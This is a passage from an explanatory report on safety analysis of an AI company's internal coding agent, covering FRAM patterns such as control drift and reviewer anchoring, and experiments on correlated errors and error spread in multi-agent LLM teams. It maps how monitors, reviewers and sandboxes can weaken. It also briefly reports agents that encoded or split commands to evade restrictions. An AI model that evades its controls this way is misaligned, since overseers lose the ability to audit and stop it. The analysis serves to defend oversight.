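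## What the method found when applied to an AI coding agent

None of those comparisons involved AI agents. In June 2026 Carlucci and colleagues applied FRAM, STPA and a third method to a coding agent that a leading AI company runs on its own code. They asked how the company could lose control of the agent, meaning that people could no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop changes made through it in time to prevent serious harm.

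Carlucci and colleagues based the imaginary company on what Anthropic, OpenAI and others had published about their safeguards, and on research and legislation. They assumed that it already takes reasonable precautions. At least some agents run in a sandbox, which restricts what they can reach. People usually approve unusual commands and review code before it joins the shared codebase. Another AI model monitors the agents' sessions, and a small team examines some of those it flags. For scale, Anthropic had described people reviewing about thirty summaries a week, while OpenAI had reported monitoring about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of 30 minutes before review.

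### Six functions and one gate

The model has four foreground functions and two background ones. In the table below, a pull request is a set of proposed code changes that a developer submits for review.

| Function | Who performs it | Main outputs | How the outputs vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| To develop software using an AI agent | Developer | Task instructions, approvals during the session, pull request | Instructions may be precise or terse, and approvals careful or automatic |
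| To generate and execute code changes | Coding agent | Code with an explanation, session logs | Code may be sound or subtly insecure, and the explanation may be mistaken |
| To integrate changes into the codebase | Automated tests, AI reviewer, human reviewer | Accepted code | Review may be thorough or cursory |
| To monitor and oversee agent activity | AI monitor, human analysts | Risk score | The score may be wrong or arrive late |
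| To provide infrastructure and computing power | Platform engineers | Computing, file and network access, logging tools | Assumed stable |
| To set and maintain policies | Safety team, leadership, security staff | Agent's standing instructions, permissions, review rules, alert thresholds | Assumed stable, except in one pattern |

Carlucci and colleagues identify integration as the point where variability from several sources comes together. The reviewer must combine the developer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review rules and the monitor's risk score into one decision to accept or reject the code. But the monitor examines a session only after it ends, so its score may arrive when the code is already in the codebase, and in practice the reviewer often decides without it.

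The choice to focus on integration rests on judgement. In the published list of aspects, integration receives three couplings directly, while the coding agent's function receives seven, from four other functions. Following Hollnagel's advice to look first at highly connected functions would therefore have meant starting with the agent. Integration deserves the attention because it is the last decision before code enters the codebase, but an ordinary diagram of the approval process would also show that.

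In the model, the policy function controls all four foreground functions, so if its outputs become looser, every safeguard does too.

### Four ways for safeguards to weaken

Carlucci and colleagues looked for possible resonance by asking what would happen if several upstream functions were at the merely acceptable end of their range at the same time. They describe four patterns.

The first is called "correlated control drift". Over weeks and months, staff grant exceptions to permissions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. They leave the review requirements unchanged while the number of pull requests grows, and don't update the agent's standing instructions after a model upgrade. Each decision is sensible by itself, but they all respond to the same pressures, such as wanting to work faster and being tired of false alarms, so they all reduce the safety margin.

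A hypothetical example shows why the shared direction matters. Suppose a dangerous change has to get past automated tests, an AI reviewer, a human reviewer and the monitor, and each independently misses 20% of such changes. All four then miss 0.16%, or one in 625. If each miss rate rises to 30%, all four miss 0.81%, or about one in 123. Increasing each miss rate by half therefore lets about five times as many dangerous changes through. If the agents also submit three times as many changes, and the same share are dangerous, about fifteen times as many dangerous changes get through as at first.

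A model upgrade can suddenly make a company's alert thresholds and monitoring rules out of date, because the company set them for the old model, which behaved differently. This could happen if staff start using a new model before the company has finished testing it or updated the monitor.

In the third pattern, codebase saturation, agent-written code becomes the standard for judging later code. The agent reads the existing codebase before it starts each task, including its own accepted work. Over months, more of the tests and documentation reflect the agent's judgement. For example, if the agent tends to consider a security check unnecessary, its tests may omit that check, and later code without the check will pass. The expense workflow had a similar loop, in which wrong payments became precedents.

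In the last pattern, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before or alongside its code tends to confirm that the code does what the agent intended instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues stress that time pressure is not the cause, and that even a careful reviewer would be affected. A company could test this by giving some reviewers the same code without the explanation.

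Drift is the closest of the four to functional resonance, because several small, acceptable changes reinforce one another. The upgrade is a single large change, and the anchoring of reviewers would happen even if nobody's work varied from day to day. Carlucci and colleagues could have found both problems by following the couplings, without considering variability.

Most of the patterns also explain how a dangerous change gets through, but not where it comes from. If the agent writes insecure code that a careful reviewer would have rejected, the accident begins with a malfunction. Codebase saturation may be an exception, since each change could be acceptable by the standards in place when it was made.

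The published model also omits the causes of the drift. Carlucci and colleagues move the policy function to the foreground for this pattern, but they give it no inputs. No coupling leads from the false alarms or the review queue back to the people who set the rules. The pattern therefore seems to come as much from general knowledge of organisations as from the model.

Carlucci and colleagues discarded two other candidates. The first was that data could leave the company through side effects of the agent's work, which they judged unrealistic under the assumed safeguards. The second was that the control infrastructure could decay, which turned out to be an ordinary software quality issue. Reporting these rejections was useful because an analysis that keeps every plausible scenario will always appear to have found something.

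### The same system under two other methods

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a method for finding missing or inconsistent responsibilities in early design documents. AI companies do not publish such a document for their internal agents, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. They found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies in it.

The sources named no person or team to carry out four important actions, including reporting incidents and pausing or restricting the use of a model. They described four technical safeguards, such as sandboxing and limits on commands, without identifying who writes the rules each one enforces. They also named an officer who could expand the use of a model before a full audit, but nobody with matching authority to reduce it. Companies may have assigned these duties privately, so the gaps may exist only in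 the public record.

For STPA, the controllers were the safety team, the software engineer and the coding agent. In one unsafe control action, the safety team shut down the agent only after it had produced something harmful. This could happen without any component breaking, if the approval procedure was slow or the warning was stuck in a queue. Carlucci and colleagues used an LLM to generate about 250 such scenarios, checked them, and had another instance of the LLM group them. The published table lists 35 types.

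Carlucci and colleagues say that FRAM adds an account of how a well-designed control structure can degrade in practice. But they link every FRAM pattern to hazards already on their STPA list, which includes safeguards that do not match the model's abilities and evaluation criteria influenced by the system under evaluation. The STPA scenarios also include excessive trust after good past performance and the gradual acceptance of warning signs that have proved harmless before. FRAM mainly added detail about how the hazards could develop, rather than new hazards.

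The methods did work well together on one point. With STECA, Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents name nobody to keep the safeguards' rules up to date, and with FRAM they described what could happen if nobody did. They recommend using STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM. But they ran the three in parallel, so they have not tested that order, and their study cannot show what a team using only one method would have missed.

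### Would a fault tree have missed the patterns?

Carlucci and colleagues object that failure-based methods need an identifiable triggering event. That objection applies to event trees, which start from such an event. A fault tree starts from the unwanted outcome, and their definition of losing control could serve as that outcome.

The drift calculation above is a small fault tree, with one AND gate joining four missed detections. An analyst could add the policy team as a common cause and recalculate as the miss rates change. The upgrade could be a basic event, "new model in use before monitor updated". A Bayesian network could represent anchoring by giving the reviewer a higher chance of missing a fault when a persuasive explanation comes with it. Codebase saturation is harder to model because fault trees cannot contain loops, so the analyst would have to recalculate for each period.

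As with the expense workflow, it is less clear whether people using these methods would have found the patterns themselves, since nobody gave them the same system to analyse. Fault-tree analysts routinely look for causes that redundant safeguards share, so they might well have noticed that one group sets the rules for every safeguard. They would have had less reason to ask how sensible people might loosen those rules over a year, because a standard fault tree describes the system at a single point in time.

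Lack of data is a better reason to avoid calculation. Carlucci and colleagues rejected numerical models of loss of control because no established framework divides the path to it into measurable steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of how models tend to behave are immature. Even without a catastrophe on record, though, a company could plant known faults in pull requests and count how many each safeguard misses.

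### An analysis without observed work

FRAM is a method for studying work-as-done, but Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that they modelled work-as-imagined. *Participatory design of an improvement intervention for the primary care management of possible sepsis* describes a FRAM model built from interviews with clinical, managerial and administrative staff, followed by a workshop where participants discussed the findings and agreed on improvements. Nobody at an AI company held similar interviews or a workshop for the coding agent.

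The four patterns are therefore hypotheses. Carlucci and colleagues did not check them against events and do not claim to have confirmed any of them. They declined to rank the patterns because they had no data on frequency or consequences. They expect other analysts to produce different models from the same documents, and regard this as normal for qualitative methods.

Carlucci and colleagues also had to override FRAM's default assumption that technology varies little, because the coding agent's work varies in much the same way as a person's. Unlike a person, the agent lacks accountability to colleagues and awareness of the situation. Its speed can also cause problems, because developers and reviewers may check work less closely when it arrives very quickly. They suggest extending the method to cover functions that are neither human nor conventional technology. However, the analysis contains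 no measurements of how much an agent's code or explanations vary.

FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. None of the four patterns requires an agent that works against its controls, and Carlucci and colleagues say that such an agent would fall outside the method's normal scope. This seriously limits a study of losing control, particularly as OpenAI's monitor had already flagged agents that encoded or split up commands to get past restrictions. Drift could make evasion easier for such an agent, but FRAM is little help in predicting what the agent would try.

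### An LLM as the analyst

Carlucci and colleagues used an LLM to help identify couplings and suggest candidate patterns. They warn that this may have influenced which patterns they considered.

An earlier experiment shows what such influence could look like. In *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, Sujan, Slater and Crumpton (2025) asked Google's Bard to model the process of getting an emergency CT scan in an English hospital. Bard listed eight reasonable functions but omitted moving the patient from the emergency department to the scanner. After a prompt about the gap, it added three more functions. When the researchers told it that every aspect needed a source in another function, it left many aspects without one.

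The variations that Bard suggested were plausible, but most were mistakes, misunderstandings or failures to follow a protocol. Sujan and colleagues had expected more about trade-offs. For example, a radiologist has to divide time between assessing new requests and reporting on completed scans, and may not want to interrupt a difficult report. Bard did better when they asked it to criticise its own model from a radiographer's perspective, and its answer included staff shortages and frequent changes to scan settings. When they asked it to act as an independent safety expert, it recommended root cause analysis, the find-and-fix approach that resilience engineers criticise. Sujan and colleagues suspect that this approach dominates the published literature and therefore Bard's answers.

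The researchers used ChatGPT, with the GPT-3.5 model, for a second example, on aircraft moving around an airport. ChatGPT produced 14 functions, but these described a single ordinary sequence of events, and its safety suggestions were again traditional. The researchers had little expertise in air traffic control, so they were less able to spot what was missing.

Current models are far more capable than Bard or GPT-3.5, so these gaps may have disappeared. Sujan and colleagues were also exploring uses rather than measuring performance, and gave each model only one system to analyse. The preference for errors over trade-offs could last longer if it does come from the literature. This preference would matter for the coding agent, because an LLM that had it would tend to suggest failures to an analyst who was looking for ordinary variability.

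Drawing the model has become easier. In *How System Analysts Can Utilise LLM’s to Generate Initial System Models*, Slater describes prompts that turn a written account of a process into a file for the FRAM Model Visualiser. The examples are making tea and preparing a ferry for departure. This saves clerical work, but a file can load correctly and still not match how the work is actually done.

### What a company could watch

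The most practical result of the coding-agent study is a set of measures that a company could track over time:

- how much agent activity the monitor covers, and whether alert thresholds are drifting
- how long it takes to intervene after an alert
- how many agent-written pull requests there are for the reviewers available
- how good a sample of the reviews is
- how many exceptions to permissions and sandbox rules exist, and how old they are

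Carlucci and colleagues argue that regulators should require regular reports of such figures, because a published safety framework shows only that a control exists, not that it still works. Because some details could help an attacker, they propose that companies publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

The list suits the drift pattern best. It has no direct measure of the delay between a model upgrade and the monitor's update, or of how many tests the agent wrote for its own code. A company worried about the second and third patterns would have to add both measures.

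Reid and colleagues suggest more detailed measures of reviewers' workload, such as the age of the approval queue, the time spent on each item, and how often reviewers overrule an agent. They also recommend planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. This is especially useful because the correct answer is known in advance, but it needs a large sample. If reviewers catch 80% of 50 planted errors, the uncertainty is about 11 percentage points either way, so the company could easily miss a fall to 70%. With 400 planted errors, the uncertainty is about 4 points.

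### Workflows with several agents

A limited search in December 2026 found no FRAM study of a workflow in which several LLM agents pass work to one another. The imaginary AI company comes close. It has a coding agent, an AI reviewer and an AI monitor, and Carlucci and colleagues note that these may share blind spots. But their model includes the reviewer and monitor only as parts of larger functions, so it does not cover what passes between the AI reviewer and the human reviewer. It also leaves out the research projects in which parallel agents share findings and code, although these projects are in their description of the company.

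Older FRAM models cover related subjects. *Proceedings of the 20th International Overture Workshop* (2022) includes diagrams of code review with and without an automated style checker. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes a service modelled with a form of FRAM. The modellers noticed that the first specification lacked several important functions. The closest medical example is the University of York's guidance on autonomous systems in healthcare.

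Gradient Institute, an Australian organisation, raised similar concerns without using FRAM. Its July 2025 report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, starts from the premise that a system of safe agents is not necessarily safe. It identifies six kinds of failure: cascading errors, poor communication, weaknesses shared by similar models, agents that conform to one another's views, agents that misjudge what others know or will do, and conflicts between agents' goals.

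Several of these begin with an error, but one of the report's invented examples does not. After a power cut, an agent that manages the grid announces that a substation is "stable", meaning it is in no immediate danger but cannot yet carry a full load. A communications agent takes the word to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second blackout. An engineer would accept the first message and a press officer might accept the second, so neither agent has clearly failed by the standards of its own field. But the two agents would presumably use the word in the same way every day. The cause is therefore a constant mismatch in meaning, which a shared definition would remove, rather than a coincidence of variations.

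In another of the report's examples, a sales agent predicts a 300% surge in demand for old games consoles. An inventory agent orders large quantities based on current prices, while a pricing agent raises those prices by 250%. Customers stop buying just as the deliveries arrive. This example is closer to resonance, because ordering more and charging more are both normal responses to such a forecast. However, a manager might well have rejected such a large price rise immediately.

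In their August 2026 report, Reid and colleagues link workflow conditions to the failures those conditions make more likely, and then to possible controls. In one of these failures, shared-understanding drift, agents keep adapting to one another's terms and files until their common picture no longer matches the facts, even though each reasons validly from what it has. Drift does not require an initial error or a single wrong decision. They also describe "diffuse causation", in which many individually reasonable actions produce the harm and investigators cannot identify a decisive step.

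Shared-understanding drift is much like codebase saturation, and the controls Reid and colleagues suggest would suit both. They recommend checking shared facts against an outside source at intervals, and marking which files an agent generated and which someone has verified. The AI company could do the same with its tests. For a company that wants to act quickly, a list of failures with controls attached is easier to use than a FRAM model. The list also draws on published experiments and conversations with industry, which the coding-agent analysis mostly lacks. But a general list cannot show where these failures would arise in one company's workflow, so someone would still have to trace the connections.

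*Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications* (Hildebrandt, 2026) arrives at the same problem through research on conversation and teamwork. It considers several agents that advise the operators of a nuclear power plant in shared chat rooms. An agent may reasonably stay silent because a question seems to belong to another specialist. If every agent does so, the operators hear nothing and may assume that all is well. Hildebrandt proposes that each agent record when it chooses not to answer and why, so that people can tell a deliberate silence from a lost message. The paper argues for this design without an experiment. Its example fits the definition of ordinary variability well, since each silence would be acceptable if one other agent had spoken.

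Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole system for such effects, first with a few agents in a sandbox and then in more realistic conditions. They suggest introducing faults, such as corrupted outputs, delayed responses and contradictory results, and measuring whether the system contains or amplifies them. This mainly tests how a workflow handles malfunctions. To look for functional resonance, testers would also have to introduce outputs that are slightly late, terse or vague but still acceptable, and check whether several together cause harm that none causes alone.

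## Experiments on how agents vary and how variation spreads

Researchers have mostly studied the parts of such a test separately. Some measure how much one agent's work varies when nothing important about the task has changed. Others examine whether different models make the same mistakes, or what happens to an error as it passes through a team. In some of these experiments, researchers plant an error and follow it, which shows how well a workflow contains malfunctions. In others, they let the agents work normally and record what varies, which is the only way to test directly whether ordinary variability builds up into harm.

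### Different answers to the same request

When its temperature setting is zero, a language model always picks the most likely next word, so it should give the same answer to the same question every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which the model Qwen3-235B received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

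All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words). They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. An editor would accept either, so this is ordinary variability in the strict sense.

The cause is rounding. A computer rounds after each step of a sum, so the order of the steps can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which its chips add numbers. The difference is usually tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and everything after that word may then change. The answer one user gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

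*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes similar effects from changing the number or version of the chips. The effects were especially strong in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. A rounding difference near the start could change the rest of the chain and affect the model's accuracy, so an agent working alone can amplify a very small variation.

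Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. The rewritten calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 requests in a test with a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the technique to SGLang, a program that many organisations use to run models.

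This would let an investigator replay a failed run exactly, but it would do little to prevent the failures in the insurance and expense examples. Customers' letters would still differ, and an agent that always leaves out the damp smell is already repeatable. There is no obvious reason why rounding differences would make several agents lenient at once, so they resemble the expense agents' independent shifts more than their shared ones.

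### Rewording a task

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested single agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from spring 2026. The agents attempted 165 research tasks from the GAIA test and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found mistakes in them.

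To test sensitivity to wording, they had GPT-4o rewrite each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations and typos. They then divided each agent's accuracy on the rewritten tasks by its accuracy on the originals. They also tested the agents with simulated tool failures and with harmless format changes, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".

The group's results pages, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, show how two models four months apart compare:

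| Result on τ-bench | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Share of accuracy kept after rewording | 87.2% | 100% |
| Share kept after format changes | 89.4% | 91.9% |
| Share kept with tool failures | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 was therefore no worse at serving customers who typed carelessly. On GAIA it kept only about 90% of its accuracy, judging by its average over both tests. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the type of task. An airline agent has few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage. An agent searching the web may follow a different plan from the first step and compound the misunderstanding.

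According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages the two tests, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed, but only two did so when the wording changed. The agents coped better with breakdowns than with everyday variation, but this is weaker support for resilience engineers than it seems, because the simulated breakdowns were mild. One call in five met a fault, and the testing software then retried the call up to three times with a rising chance of success. By the published procedure, only about 2% of calls reached the agent as lasting failures.

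The rewordings did not always preserve a task's difficulty either. One GAIA question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A published rewording names Paris, which saves the agent a step. The score can also hide changes, because an agent that fails five tasks it had solved before rewording and solves five it had failed keeps 100% of its accuracy.

### Repeating a task

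Each agent also attempted every task five times without any change in wording, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues calculated:

outcome consistency = (2 × share of runs that succeed − 1)²

An agent that succeeds every time or fails every time scores 1. An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An earlier version of the formula wrongly gave zero to every task with mixed results, so figures from the preprint are too low.

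On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.829 and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.795, a small gain compared with the increase in accuracy. An agent would score 0.829 if about seven of the 26 tasks had a different outcome in one run out of five and the rest never changed. Outcomes varied more on GAIA. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* reports outcome scores of 0.64 to 0.72 for the six agents with the best overall consistency, equivalent to one odd run in five on roughly half the tasks. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall than their predecessors.

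An agent can be consistent without being right. In Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the small 2024 model scored 0.761 for consistency but solved only 20.5% of the tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a problem.

These measurements show that agents vary a good deal, but mostly in whether they succeed. A failed run is unacceptable by definition, so it cannot count as ordinary variability. The record of each agent's actions is more relevant. It shows that agents chose similar types of action across runs but often took them in a different order. If both orders lead to a correct refund, a customer would accept either. In a team, though, another agent might rely on a particular order, and Rabanser and colleagues tested only agents working alone.

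### Models that make the same mistakes

The chance of a wrong payment in the expense workflow more than doubled when the agents shifted together. The usefulness of a second model's check also depends on whether agents shift together in practice.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. In one collection, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. In another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

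Random choice is a low baseline because the people who write such questions try to make the wrong options tempting, so even two students who had never met would agree more often than chance. But tempting options cannot explain why some pairs of models agreed more than others. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors.

More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. This may be partly because good models fail mainly on the hardest questions, or on questions where the answer key is wrong and the models agree on the right answer. Either way, a company that buys the two best models can't assume that one will catch the other's mistakes.

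The third part of the study is the clearest parallel with the expense agents. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well applicants' résumés matched job descriptions, and rated 450 of the pairs by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences between their ratings and the human ones had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together. A rating slightly above or below a person's is often acceptable, so these differences are closer to small shared shifts than to shared errors.

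However, the method itself produces some of that correlation. If the person rates a résumé unusually low, both models appear too generous. If human and model ratings were equally noisy, two models with nothing in common would still have a correlation of 0.5. A better study would compare each model with the average of several human raters.

Later results support the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

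### What shared mistakes do to a vote

Voting is attractive because it can greatly reduce the error rate when models' errors are independent. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, describe a commercial system that sends each small task to several models and takes the most common answer. They calculate that if each of five models errs on 5% of tasks, the majority will be wrong on only 0.11%. Their proof assumes that errors are independent and that models that err rarely choose the same wrong answer. The results on shared errors contradict these assumptions.

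As with the two pumps, even a small shared cause can make the calculated failure rate much too low. If one fifth of each model's errors come from something that misleads every model at once, the vote fails on at least 1% of tasks, however many models take part. That is about nine times the calculated rate.

A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) leads to a simple way of expressing this loss. If *n* voters have an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry as much information as this number of independent voters:

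effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.42 among leading models from different companies as they judged which of two answers was better. At that correlation, nine voters are worth about 2.1 independent ones, and no number of voters is worth more than 2.4. Judges from Google's Gemini family had almost the same correlation with one another, 0.40, so using models from different companies did not make the judges more independent. Pairing a leading model with one whose weights are free to download lowered the correlation to 0.07. But the downloadable models were also less accurate on this test, and the most independent panel did not always give the best majority decision. The low correlation between the two kinds of model matches the vote on chemical-hazard pages, where Gemini and the small Qwen model never failed on the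 same run.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar figure, about 2.2 effective votes, for a panel of nine models. The panel was not meaningfully better than its best member. Giving more weight to the better judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what nine independent judges would achieve.

*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used five models to decide whether software packages involve cryptography, and calculated that their judgments were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations. But the calculation counts all agreement, including agreement on correct answers, so five models that were always right would count as only one. To find out whether the models' judgments are independent, researchers have to compare their errors, which requires knowing the right answers.

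### Following a planted error

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 false statements in the work of the first of four agents that analyse company finances. As the agents passed the work on, a false number became part of a calculation, then a sentence in a report, then a conclusion that the editing agent approved. GPT-4o, used as a checker, detected 72.0% of the false statements after the first agent but only 50.9% after the fourth.

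A checker can compare a false number with its source, but the number may no longer appear in the conclusion drawn from it. An omission such as the damp smell could be even harder to detect, because the text contains nothing to compare with the source. But Singh and Pawar did not test omissions, and GPT-4o is much weaker than current models.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) followed a planted error through teams built with common software frameworks and measured the share of agents that had adopted it after each message. Where the framework arranged agents in a chain, the error moved along one agent at a time. In the paper's mathematical model, teams whose agents hear from many others are more exposed, because each repetition gives an agent another chance to accept the error. For example, if an agent has a 30% chance of accepting the error from another agent, the chance rises to 51% after hearing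 it from two agents and 66% after three.

The researchers placed the error in the first agent's instructions. Agents are supposed to follow instructions, so they might accept such an error more readily than a one-off mistake by another agent. The experiment shows how a team's structure affects an error that agents accept, but it may overstate how easily everyday errors spread.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that stronger models could make the problem worse because they write more persuasive explanations, which lead other agents to defer to them. In the observations it describes, groups of large models reached near-total agreement and corrected hardly any errors, while small models stayed more independent. This is a position paper, and its claim is worth testing with current models, since a stronger model might also be better at noticing when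 another agent's persuasive explanation is wrong.

### Teams working normally

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the largest team experiment, without planting any errors. They compared one agent with four kinds of team on web research, financial analysis, planning in a Minecraft environment, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. They tested 260 combinations in total, using up to nine models for each test, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The single agent and the teams all had the same tools, instructions and overall computing budget.

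| Arrangement | Mean success | Failures compared with one agent | Turns per task | Published "error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Separate agents, with their answers simply joined | 37.0% | 1.18 | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate with one another | 47.7% | 0.98 | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| A coordinator directing other agents | 46.3% | 1.01 | 27.7 | 4.4 |
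| A coordinator, with agents also talking to each other | 45.2% | 1.03 | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The last column gives Kim and colleagues' estimate, from the text of the traces, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. Separate agents scored 17.2 on this measure but failed only 18% more often than one agent, so the figure should not be read as a ratio of error rates. After allowing for other differences between the teams, Kim and colleagues found no significant link between the measure and success. They also used one value for each arrangement across all six tests, so the analysis could hardly separate the measure's effect from the effects of the arrangement's other features.

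*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) compares these figures with a mathematical limit. If a team fails whenever at least one of its *n* agents makes an error that nobody corrects, and each agent errs with probability *p*, the team's chance of failure is at most *n* × *p*. Three agents could therefore fail at most three times as often as one. A true ratio of 17 would have been strong evidence that something other than individual errors was causing failures. The actual ratios, between 0.98 and 1.18, provide no such evidence.

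The averages hide large differences between tasks. On financial analysis, a coordinated team succeeded 63.1% of the time and a single agent 34.9%, because the work divides into separate searches. On the planning test, the team succeeded 28.2% of the time and the single agent 56.8%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three turns. The team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although neither job needed its own agent, and used up its budget on messages.

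In the planning test, a team could fail even when every agent did a reasonable job. The cause was a poor division of labour that did the same harm on every run, so a designer could fix it without considering variability.

Kim and colleagues report a result that is closer to functional resonance. They counted cases of "numerical drift", in which rounding or unit conversions accumulated until an answer was more than 5% off. A single agent showed this in 20.9–24.1% of cases. The rate fell to 18.3% in teams with a coordinator or a debate, but rose to 26.4% when agents had both a coordinator and direct contact with each other. Each act of rounding might be acceptable, so this category could include cases of small variations adding up. It also includes mistakes in converting units, and the published figures do not separate the two.

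*Hallucination Cascade* (2026) studied a chain of three agents that each refine the previous agent's text, a setup closer to the insurer's summaries. The score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, so the chain damped this kind of error. But factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. An agent that removes doubtful statements may also remove some true ones.

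A loss of two points is small and might not matter in a chain of three agents. If a document kept losing one point at each hand-off, it would lose about ten points after passing through ten agents, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the loss continues at that rate. We also can't tell from the averages whether a single important fact disappeared, as happened before the insurer's wrong payment and led to it.

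### What damping costs

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a coordinator reduced several kinds of error. For instance, agents working alone failed to use information they already had in 15.8–25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% with a coordinator. But working with a coordinator took nearly four times as many turns. With a fixed budget, the extra turns left less computing power for the task itself, which helps explain why reducing these errors did not raise the average success rate. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. As models improve, more tasks will pass that threshold, and using a team will have to be justified by something other than accuracy, such as speed.

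Where a company places its checks can matter a lot. Singh and Pawar used the same tools to check the work either at each hand-off or only at the end. With checks at each hand-off, 16.2% of the planted falsehoods survived. With a single check at the end, 58.4% survived, only 2.3 percentage points fewer than with no check. Part of the difference may come from checking more often, since four agents have three hand-offs, but the poor result at the end suggests that timing matters too. A company that can run only one check should put it after the first agent, where Singh and Pawar found that 75.4% of the falsehoods were still catchable.

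Companies can also save money by verifying only close decisions. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one of seven model judges with a signal from a separate verification procedure. The panel became more accurate, although its number of effective votes did not clearly increase. All of the improvement came from cases in which one vote could change the result, so a company could skip verification in the others. Most errors would remain, because only 199 of the panel's 569 errors were in close votes. In the other 370, the judges were wrong by a larger majority.

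Mixing different models is easy to set up but does not reliably help. In a small trial on web research, Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams. The teams that debated did 2 percentage points better than teams made up only of the stronger model, while those with a coordinator did 12.6 points worse.

Structured hand-offs have the weakest evidence, although safety advice often recommends them. None of these experiments compared agents that exchange free text with the same agents filling in a form. MetaGPT, one of the frameworks in *From Spark to Fire*, organises its agents around standard operating procedures, but the planted error still passed between them. An agent can also fill a compulsory field in a form with a false entry.

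### What a clean test would need

A limited search in December 2026 found no experiment on LLM agents that recorded both whether each agent's output was acceptable by itself and whether the combined result was harmful. Rabanser and colleagues graded only the final results of single agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues counted errors in teams but did not identify the failures that happened without any error. Without both records, researchers cannot distinguish functional resonance from an ordinary mistake that went unnoticed.

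The expense company could run such a test on its own workflow. It would process a set of similar claims many times and save every record, note and score. People who did not know how a run ended would judge each output separately, as its usual recipient would. Another expert would decide which claims a person should have reviewed. The important runs are those in which the judges accepted every output but the software still paid a claim it should not have.

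Even a few such runs would show that acceptable outputs can combine badly. To find out whether the combination matters, the company could then vary each agent's output in turn while keeping the other two at a typical version. If none of these runs led to a wrong payment, that would suggest that no single agent's variation is enough to cause one.

The company would also need to compare the actual rate of wrong payments with the rate the agents' measured shifts would produce if the agents varied independently, which was 14.8% in the earlier example. If the actual rate were clearly higher, it would show that the agents were reinforcing one another by shifting together.

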